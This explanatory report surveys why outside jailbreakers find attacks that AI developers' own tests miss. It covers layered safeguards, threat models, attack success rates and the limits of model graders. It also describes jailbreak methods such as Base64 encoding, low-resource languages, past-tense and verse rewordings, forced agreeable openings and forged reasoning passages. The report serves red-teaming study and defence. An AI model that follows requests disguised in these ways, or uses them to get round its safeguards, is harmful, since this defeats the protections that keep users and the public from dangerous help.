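# Why human jailbreakers find prompt strategies that AI developers miss, and whether automated red-teaming can close the gap

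## What a jailbreak is and how developers test for one

Large language models are AI programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that build the most capable ones, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do not want them to help with everything, because a model that can explain virology to a student might also help someone build a weapon. So developers add safeguards, and before release they attack their own model to test whether the safeguards work. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), but researchers consistently find more, some using approaches that the developer's own tests never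 tried.

### The layers of protection

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. In adversarial training, which is part of this work, the requests are wrapped in attacks so that the model learns to resist those too. This training makes the model likely to refuse but does not guarantee it. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model that anyone can download, 100 times each without using any tricks. For half of the requests, a second language model acting as grader found at least one harmful answer among the 100 replies.

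Safety classifiers are separate models that scan the main model's inputs and outputs and block what they score as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes two steps. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on hacking or on biological and chemical risks. If it does, a slower model identifies what kind of threat, if any, the reply poses and blocks high-risk replies. Anthropic uses a similar cascade for its Claude models, with a check that takes little compute on all traffic and a stronger classifier for suspicious exchanges. The stronger classifier reads the request and reply together, because a reply written in code looks harmless without the request that set up the code.

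Classifiers sometimes block harmless questions and sometimes miss harmful ones, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic chose to err towards blocking. A cybersecurity request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers also block some legitimate work.

The outermost layer deals with accounts. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds and can restrict, suspend or ban them. Accounts it rates as higher-risk also get a model that refuses a broader range of requests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This layer works much better against people who need repeated attempts than against someone who succeeds on the first.

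Because of these layers, a jailbreak that works on the model may not work on the product. OpenAI runs some of its published jailbreak tests with the classifiers switched off, so an attack that succeeds in those tests may still fail against the service customers use.

### Jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

Suppose a public library runs an AI assistant that is forbidden to reveal the endings of detective novels. When a reader asks who the murderer is, the assistant politely refuses. The reader then asks for a school play based on the last chapter, and the assistant writes a scene that names the murderer. This second request is a jailbreak because it gets the assistant to reveal what it was forbidden to reveal. If the same request works for every detective novel in the library, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works for a whole class of forbidden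 requests.

Prompt injection works through material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone. Another reader asks the library's assistant to compare reviews of three new novels. One of the web pages contains a line, invisible to human visitors, that instructs any AI program to recommend one of the novels above the others, and the assistant does so. The user is the victim, and the attacker is whoever wrote the page. OpenAI calls this "indirect" injection. It uses "direct" injection for users' own attempts to override the developer's instructions to the model, which is close to jailbreaking.

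Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI reasons that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help when things go wrong, so one bad answer that slips past one layer of safeguards matters less than a method that keeps working. Xander Davies, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, contrasts a one-off toxic reply with a recipe that consistently yields accurate harmful information. Anthropic's draft scheme for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks also includes breadth as one of its four scales. The other three measure how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort is needed to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

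People can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied it was not a real one. Both sides can be sincere, because a model can produce a response it would normally withhold even if that response gives no one a dangerous capability.

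### Who attacks the model before release

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses so they can be fixed. Developers do it with their own staff, with invited outsiders, and with software, usually another language model that writes attacks, tries them and improves them. These methods can be combined. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes people writing a first set of attack prompts by hand and software then generating more from them.

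A developer's own staff usually test a model first, since they see its earliest versions and know what it is expected to be able to do. They can also see things that no customer can. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could see Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and the confidential policies behind its safeguards, so they could often tell why an attack had failed. Developers use software during training to generate attacks for adversarial training, and again before release to rerun old attacks and search for new ones. Invited outsiders can join at any stage from an early snapshot onwards. For Astra, they included four private red-teaming firms, which were told which layer had blocked each attempt.

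Ahmad and colleagues describe a drawback to testing at each stage. An early snapshot lacks the finished product's safeguards, so a weakness found there may be gone by release. Versions close to release may still lack account enforcement. Only the released product has every safeguard in place, and by then the public is using it too. Developers therefore keep testing after release, through rapid-response teams and bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report a weakness. Release also gives people who weren't invited to test the model their first chance to jailbreak it.

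### Threat models

No developer can test everything, so testing starts from a threat model, which is a set of stated assumptions about who attacks, what access they have, how much effort they make, and what counts as harm. Ahmad and colleagues summarize it as the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

OpenAI distinguishes a novice attacker who pursues a known pathogen from an expert who pursues a new one, and considers lone individuals, organised groups, state programmes and insiders. Attackers may have access through an ordinary chat window, a programming interface that allows thousands of automated queries, or a trusted researcher's stolen account.

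Testers can measure an attacker's effort in time or money. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests safeguards for the leading companies, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Computer Weekly reported that this time had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably. These measures fit OpenAI's stated aim. The company expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type, and tries to make them slow and laborious to find.

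The most consequential distinctions developers make are about harm. Anthropic, for instance, does not try to stop people from extracting the standing instructions it gives Claude, because it publishes them anyway. Its threat model therefore excludes tricks that extract them, however clever.

### One strategy, many prompts

A prompt is a particular piece of text, and an attack strategy is the general idea behind it. Many prompts can carry out the same strategy. In the library example, "present the ending as a play" is a strategy, and each request for a play, a puppet show or a radio drama is a prompt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes much the same distinction. It defines an attack instance as a transformation that turns a forbidden request P into a new prompt P′, and a jailbreaking method as a procedure for producing such transformations.

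The difference matters a lot to a defender, because if the library blocks the words "school play", the radio drama still works. Automated red-teamers have had a related weakness. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) noted that they could produce many examples but often repeated known strategies or produced novel ones that did not work. Whether this is still true two years later is one of the main disagreements about automated red-teaming.

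### Three senses of "not anticipated"

When people say that a developer did not anticipate an outsider's jailbreak, they may mean any of three things.

The strategy may have been **known but untested**. In that case, the library's staff had read about the play trick but had never tested it on this version of the assistant, or had tested it only in English. With better records and more test runs, they would have caught it.

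The jailbreak may have been a **new combination** of known strategies. The staff tested the play trick and requests in Welsh separately, and the assistant resisted both, but nobody tested a request for a play in Welsh. More test runs help here too, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifty known strategies make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, before any changes in wording.

The strategy may instead have been **new in kind**, relying on something about the model that nobody had planned to test. Ahmad and colleagues mention that testers of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, discovered that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary writing into strings of letters and digits. Rerunning old attacks would not have revealed this ability, but once the testers had found it, OpenAI built further tests around it.

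OpenAI's testing of Astra divides along roughly similar lines, though a variation is not quite the same as a combination. The company reran known jailbreaks and found no material regressions. It also tried systematic variations of established attacks on a benchmark that measures whether a model can write working software exploits, and none produced a working exploit. It then ran an automated search for new methods, which did find jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. These are one company's results for one model.

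Real cases are harder to classify than the library example. A method may be new to the developer even though hobbyists have traded it for months, and an outsider who succeeds can rarely tell what the company had already tried.

### Attack success rate

Most claims about how well a safeguard or an attack works are stated as an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which an attack works. The meaning of the rate depends heavily on which of the two is counted.

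Suppose 20 people each try 10 scenarios once, and each scenario is broken by exactly one person. The success rate per attempt is 10/200, or 5%, but the group has broken 100% of the scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would break a given scenario about 64% of the time, and the group would rarely break all ten. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result, which suggests that different people are good at breaking different things.

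The same arithmetic applies to one person who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if p is 1%, 90 attempts give roughly a 60% chance.

Researchers have mistakenly compared success rates that allowed different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a well-known comparison in which one attack scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first score counted a request as broken if the attack succeeded with the best of 392 replies, while the second used a single reply. In their own experiment, they asked Llama 2 each question 50 times without a jailbreak, at a setting that makes its replies unusually random, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the questions. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had a reported rate of 88% on that model, though with a different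 grader. Requiring an attack to work repeatedly before it counts can also lower the rate, and *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the drop can be sharp even when the attack stays the same.

The choice of grader affects the measured success rate as much as the choice of unit does. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer. In 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed from one of the three models they tested, the model had only translated the request back into English.

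Developers' own figures need the same care. OpenAI reports that a set of prompt injections from the security firm Gray Swan had an attack success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor. Those are the estimated chances of at least one success within 15 attempts at a scenario, and they would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on its newest classifiers, or 0.005 per thousand. The per-attempt rate helps in estimating how long an attacker must keep trying, and so how much time account monitoring has to notice. It is little help in judging whether a successful attack exists, and a single one may be enough if it is a universal jailbreak that someone can write down and pass on.

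This report covers why people outside AI companies keep finding strategies that the companies' own tests missed, and whether more outside testers, or software that searches for attacks by itself, could close the gap.

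## First explanation: safety training covers less than the model can do

One explanation for the outsiders' success is a flaw in the model itself. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up languages, codes, literary forms and a great deal of knowledge. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples. If it doesn't cover everything the model learned in pretraining, users can ask for forbidden things in ways the model understands but hasn't learned to refuse.

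### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) contains the version of this explanation that later researchers usually cite. It proposes two mechanisms and tests both on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were then among the most capable models available.

They called the first mechanism **competing objectives**. Training pushes a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. In one attack, the user tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction is harmless by itself, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the phrase. In the text the model learned from, passages that start this way almost never turn into refusals, so the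 most likely continuation is the forbidden answer. If this account is right, an agreeable phrase should work better than a neutral one. GPT-4 answered seven of 32 harmful requests when the phrase was agreeable, and two when it was just "Hello!".

The second mechanism, **mismatched generalization**, occurs when a request falls within what the model learned in pretraining but outside what refusal training covered. It can happen even when the model's goals don't conflict. The main example is Base64, which a large model learns to read from its pretraining data. The model follows instructions written in Base64, but its tendency to refuse doesn't carry over, probably because refusal training contains few or no requests that look so unnatural. When both request and reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it wasn't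 capable enough to make sense of the text.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods in all, using 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. The developers had therefore already worked on requests like these, yet for every request at least one method got an answer from each model. Combinations of methods worked best. On Claude, dictating the opening phrase never worked alone and Base64 alone worked on 38% of requests, but combining the two with a ban on the usual words of refusal worked on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) plausibly attributes this to each added technique taking the request further from anything in the refusal training.

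Training a model against one kind of attack did little to protect it from others. A popular role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing website worked for 75% of requests to GPT-4 but for none to Claude, apparently because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Claude refused even a harmless question in the same format, but other attacks still worked on it.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not solve either problem. The usual method of refusal training rewards good behaviour but also penalises the model for drifting far from its pretrained version, so the conflict between objectives is part of the method. Larger models also gain new abilities that refusal training then has to cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards must be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

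Later evidence supports part of this. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues ran 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models and measured how much worse the models then did on ordinary tests. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, and the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. An attacker who uses a convoluted jailbreak therefore loses less of the model's ability when the model is more capable.

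But refusal training has also become broader. *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety tests, includes a set of attacks called "Jailbroken", apparently named after Wei and colleagues' paper. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 84 out of 100 for robustness on that set, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 99. The same two models scored 5 and 75 against an adaptive attack, which changes in response to the model. Developers seem to have fixed most of the weaknesses that researchers described in 2023 but to have had more trouble with adaptive attacks, although two open Qwen models scored at least 98 on both tests. Newer models are not always safer. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the same two families of attack succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1.

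The two mechanisms remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not see the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could only check that attacks built on their theory worked. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood".

### Rare languages, the past tense and verse

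Three studies by outside researchers show the pattern in a very simple form. The researchers changed only the wording of requests, not their meaning.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try four low-resource languages (languages with little text available for training) and use whichever worked would have succeeded on 79% of the requests, compared with 11% for four widely used languages. Mismatched generalization predicts this result, because GPT-4 had learned enough Zulu to answer but its refusal training had not carried over.

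The researchers also tried Base64, but by then it worked on only 0.2% of requests. OpenAI had apparently fixed that vulnerability within months, while another of the same type remained.

The 79% should be read with some care because scores for translation attacks depend heavily on the grader, as Nguyen and colleagues found. Yong and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by labelling replies by hand and putting those that merely translated the request in a separate "unclear" class. But they counted any on-topic reply that engaged with the request as a success, whether or not it would have helped anyone do harm.

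The past-tense attack of 2024 uses plain English, so it is harder to explain by safety training that missed some unusual skill. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people had done such things. They allowed 20 rewrites per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. The success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%, though a different grader put the latter figure at 65%. A single rewrite was enough for 57% of requests. Future-tense rewrites worked less well, succeeding on 61% of requests with GPT-4o and 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 53% for past-tense rewrites on the same Claude model. The researchers suggest that refusal training may contain more requests about future or hypothetical acts, or that models treat questions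 about history as harmless.

GPT-4o was reasonably well defended by the standards of the time. An older automated attack, which adds strings of odd characters to a request, still succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to GPT-4o. OpenAI had dealt with that known attack but missed a simpler one, putting the request in the past tense. The past tense also worked for 78% of requests to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model released in September 2024, though many of the answers were vaguer. Because o1-preview is an old model, this result doesn't show whether the attack works on the models of 2026.

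In the same study, the researchers tested a fix by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed into a much larger number of normal conversations. When the refusals made up 5% of the mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0% on requests that weren't in the training set. But the model also refused 22% of harmless questions on sensitive topics, up from 3%. With refusals at 2% of the mix, it refused only 6% of the harmless questions, but the attack still worked 24% of the time.

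In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems in English and Italian and gave each poem once to each of 25 models. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, Claude Opus 4.1 to seven, GPT-5 to two, and the small GPT-5 nano to none.

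Their second experiment is a better test of whether verse itself makes attacks more successful, because each poem can be compared with a prose version of the same request. A language model turned 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, and the average attack success rate rose from 8% to 43%. Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model was again the most resistant and the largest the least. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may not understand what a metaphorical request means. If so, verse would be a second case, after Base64, in which an ability makes a model easier to jailbreak.

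*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) followed up by adding and removing poetic devices in 30 pairs of prose and verse requests. Removing the rhyme scheme turned five of the 30 successful poems into refusals, and adding rhyme to prose turned seven of the 30 refusals into unsafe answers. No single device accounted for the effect, but the total number of stylistic oddities seemed to matter. This fits the idea that the requests had moved away from what the refusal training covered, though 30 pairs is a small sample.

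### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces one family of failures to a more specific cause: models go by the style of a passage much more than by the hidden label marking its source. A chat system feeds its model one continuous stream of text, in which these labels mark what comes from the developer, the user, a web page, or the model's own reasoning. The labels are supposed to settle how much authority each passage has. A model should follow its user's instructions, for example, but treat a web page only as information.

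The main experiment added a passage to each harmful request that imitated the model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. The passage was labeled as user text, so a model that relied on labels would have treated it like the rest of the user's message. Six OpenAI models answered at most 4% of harmful requests, whether plain or combined with standard jailbreaks. With the imitation reasoning, the average rose to about 60%, and the three GPT-5 models among them ranged from 17% to 52%. OpenAI has also reported a "fake chain-of-thought" attack.

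Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when another model rewrote the passages to keep the argument and remove the typical phrasing of machine reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues then studied four open models with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages with different labels, so the probes could learn only how a label changes that activity. When they relabelled users' messages from real conversations as tool output, the category that covers web pages, the probes still rated the text as 76–88% likely to be the user's.

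The degree of this confusion also predicted whether prompt injection would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a private file to a stranger, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe measured the least resemblance to a user's command and 70% of the time when it measured the most.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist attacks mainly by recognising ones they have seen before, rather than by keeping track of who is speaking. If so, a model can score almost perfectly on a fixed list of attacks and still fail against a new one. The evidence is stronger for this behaviour than for the account of its internal cause, which rests on four mid-sized open models and may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

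### Proofs that some holes must remain

Several groups have tried to prove that no amount of training or filtering can remove every vulnerability. Each proof depends on assumptions that real systems meet to varying degrees.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

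P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone types a prompt, and refusal training makes it small. The proof assumes that α is above zero, that the bad part behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that the two parts stay distinguishable, so that text typical of the bad part keeps looking less typical of the good one. It also assumes that the model's weights don't change during use.

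A prompt s then shifts the balance. The odds that the model continues as the bad part rather than the good part become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

An attacker can raise these odds by writing text that the bad part would be much more likely to produce than the rest of the model. If each sentence adds at least β to the logarithm of the odds on average, a prompt of about (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences is enough to bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad part's. This length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad part much rarer adds few sentences. If β is 2 and the bad part has a weight of one in a million, about seven sentences make the odds even. If further training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only three or four more.

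Real chat models easily meet two of the assumptions. Their weights don't change during a conversation, and training normally makes bad behaviour rare without removing it. The doubtful assumption is that a model contains a part that stays bad and distinguishable. Nobody can extract such a part, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. About three sentences from the copy made the original disagreeable too. This result gives the assumption some support, but making a model rude is very different from getting accurate instructions for a weapon, and the theorem covers only the character of the next sentence. It also covers only a model on its own, without classifiers or account bans.

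Developers add classifiers partly to catch what refusal training misses. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give three arguments that such filters have limits too. The first relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a certain way, such as acting as a virus. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones.

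Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. It has three premises:

- The model can put its reply into any reversible code that the user describes.
- A forbidden text is still forbidden in code if the user can decode it.
- The filter sees only the reply and doesn't know which code the user has in mind.

Any innocent-looking reply could then be a forbidden one in disguise, so a consistent filter must block everything or nothing. Real models only partly meet the first premise because they make mistakes with complicated codes, though tools that run programs help them. Developers can avoid the third premise by having the filter read the request along with the reply, as Anthropic's stronger classifier does, so the proof doesn't apply to that classifier.

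The third argument is that an attacker can split a forbidden task into harmless pieces and ask for each in a separate conversation. For example, if the library's assistant is not allowed to reveal the murderer in a detective novel, a reader could ask which characters return in the sequel and notice who is missing. A filter that checks each conversation separately cannot detect this. But the attacker must know how the pieces fit together, which may be the hardest part of a dangerous task.

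*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that does much less computation than the model it guards cannot catch some harmful prompts that the model can read. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to open. Opening the standard kind requires computing r^(2^t) mod n, which means starting with r and squaring t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know the two secret primes whose product is n. An attacker can lock a harmful request in such a puzzle and hide it in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. A model with enough time can open the puzzle, but a much faster filter cannot tell that the prompt contains one.

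The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. It also needs the filter to be much weaker than the model, which fairly describes the checks that developers run on all traffic because they use little compute. But Ball and colleagues prove only that such filters cannot protect one particular model, which they constructed to unlock hidden requests and obey them. They admit that this model is contrived. Their companion result covers filters of replies, even filters more powerful than the model, but it too depends on a specially constructed model, as well as a specially constructed measure of harm. The lesson for real products is closer to that of Base64, that a filter cannot flag harmful text it cannot decode.

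The proofs make it reasonable to expect that some jailbreaks will always exist, as OpenAI already accepts, but they don't show that a person could find one for a particular product in a reasonable time.

### Why outsiders would find the holes first

The main objection to this explanation is that it accounts for the holes in safety training but not for who finds them. A developer can read the same papers as everyone else, has better access to the model, and can use Wei and colleagues' two mechanisms to invent attacks. The three rewordings were also well within a large company's means. Google charged two cents to translate a thousand characters when Yong and colleagues ran their test. A few hundred training examples were enough to stop the past-tense attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they also made the model refuse some harmless requests. OpenAI seems not to have thought of trying the past tense.

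A defender of this explanation can reply that there are too many possible rewordings for any company to try, while an outsider needs only one that works. This is true, and it probably explains why developers never find every rewording that works. But the reply attributes much of the outsiders' success to the number and variety of people searching, rather than to the training.

The differences between companies are also hard to explain this way. All nine companies in the verse study pretrain their models and then give them some form of safety training. Yet putting requests into verse raised the success rate by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models, 7 for OpenAI's and 3 for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose. If the two-stage method alone explained the failures, the companies' models should have had similar weaknesses. Some companies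 must have trained or tested for things that others left out.

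## Second explanation: developers test against the attacks they have defined

If companies train their models in much the same way and the models still have different weaknesses, differences in testing may explain why. Developers mostly fix the failures they find in testing, and what they find depends on which harms, formats and attacks their staff thought to include. Outsiders aren't limited to those. On this view, developers could close much of the gap by testing for more.

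### How a safety test is built

Suppose the library wants to check that its assistant keeps the endings of detective novels secret. The staff use the written rule to write a few hundred requests for endings. They send these to the assistant, have a second model grade the replies, and open the service if fewer than 1% of the replies reveal an ending. AI developers' tests usually have the same four parts (a policy, prompts, a grader and a threshold), and each part leaves something out.

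The list of harms often comes from a policy. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on AI models, describes one research team that took 11 categories of harm from OpenAI's and Meta's rules for users and wrote harmful requests for each. Other lists are much more detailed, with up to 61 types of harm, but no list includes a harm that nobody has thought of. The library's rule mentions only detective novels, so nobody checks whether the assistant spoils thrillers.

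In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) from Microsoft's red team point out that benchmarks, the standard test sets used to compare models, measure only harms that people already recognise. When the team wanted to know whether a new model was persuasive enough to run scams, it had to invent a test. It connected the model to speech software and built a demonstration of an automated scam caller.

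A policy can also make a test very narrow. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. One of them had written prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any term from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A test like this cannot detect a harmful answer that avoids the listed terms.

Next, staff write or collect prompts, and what they write depends on their instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An attacking model used each version to write 100 attacks and tried them on five open models. About 22% of attacks succeeded when the instructions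 included examples, compared with 14% when they didn't. Definitions of harm had the opposite effect, with 15% of attacks succeeding with them and 19% without them. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success almost as much as changing the model under attack.

The examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so something else about those sets may explain part of the difference. People may also respond to instructions differently than the attacking model does. Still, a test may find few failures because of its instructions rather than because the model is safe.

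Developers can also leave out whole formats when they define the attacks to test. Of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed, 12 worked mainly on text models and eight on image models, but only two on video and two on audio. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the request was part of an image, which a text-only test would have missed.

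The evidence on languages is more mixed. Microsoft trained its Phi-3.5 models for safety only in English, yet their refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. In 2023, GPT-4 failed in languages with less available text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say such languages need further study.

Tests of a model on its own also leave out the tools and software around it. One Microsoft operation combined several prompt injections to extract private user data from a product. Another found a flaw unrelated to the model, an outdated video-processing component that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models and neglects what cybersecurity has learned about testing whole systems.

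### The grader and the threshold

People cannot read tens of thousands of replies, so developers and researchers usually have a language model grade them. In the experiment on instructions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each reply out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. The attack success rate therefore didn't distinguish a detailed recipe from a barely useful hint, or a reply that scored 5 from a flat refusal. A rate calculated this way doesn't show how harmful the worst reply was. Yet 20 of the 28 studies that *SoK* (2026) surveyed judged attacks by success rate alone.

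Graders also make many mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared them with human verdicts on 596 replies from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests with tools for grading the answers. Three general chat models were right 81–94% of the time when they flagged a reply as harmful, but they caught only 6–65% of the replies that people had judged harmful. A classifier built for the task caught 97%, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was a false positive.

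Graders are easy to fool, even by accident. In the same study, adding harmless framing around a harmful reply reversed the chat models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. A single sentence of refusal at the start was often enough, so a model that declines and then answers anyway could pass a test it should fail.

Errors in the other direction make an attack look better than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) discusses models that give deceptive answers that sound harmful, which graders count as successful attacks. It concludes that a new attack may score highly because it is better at breaking the model or only because it is better at exploiting the grader's errors.

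Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model graders work well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team needed human specialists. Developers worry most about two of those three fields, so grading errors there could matter most.

Finally, developers have to decide whether the results are good enough for release. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly described exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Claude 2. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers proposed or made fixes instead, which may have been the right response, but they often published too little for outsiders to judge whether the fixes were sufficient.

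### The multi-turn study of 2024

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, showed how much a test can miss when it leaves out long conversations. Most of them worked at Scale AI, which red-teams models commercially. At the time, researchers mainly tested new defences with automated attacks that had to succeed in a single turn (one message and one reply).

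The study covered four defences, all built on the small open model Llama 3 8B, and used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks against three of the defences. For the fourth, CYGNET, they used its developers' published results.

Experienced red-teamers then tried the same requests through a chat window, with no access to the model's internals. Each had up to 30 minutes per request and no information about what the others had tried. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and if they rejected it, a third red-teamer tried. GPT-4o then checked the approved attacks and discarded some, so the final figures are probably a little low.

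The table gives the share of the 240 requests on which each kind of attack worked.

| Defence | Human red-teamers, many turns | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) |

Li and colleagues' main claim was that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit success rates under automated single-turn attacks. This fits LAT and CYGNET, but people broke RR only about half the time, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. The automated tests may also have ranked the defences incorrectly, since CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against people. However, the CYGNET figures come from two different set-ups.

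The red-teamers also attacked a model from which researchers had tried to erase dangerous biological knowledge. They spent 240 hours on 43 questions, and their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. Li and colleagues later published 537 of the jailbreaks, containing 2,912 prompts, after removing sensitive material.

The comparison has a serious confound: the human attackers also had more turns than the automated ones, and about 92% of their successful attacks on HarmBench used more than one. They could send as many messages as they liked within the time limit, and up to three people could try each request. An automated attack that works over several turns already existed, but its code wasn't public, so the study lacks the most useful comparison. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as proof that people are better attackers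 than software.

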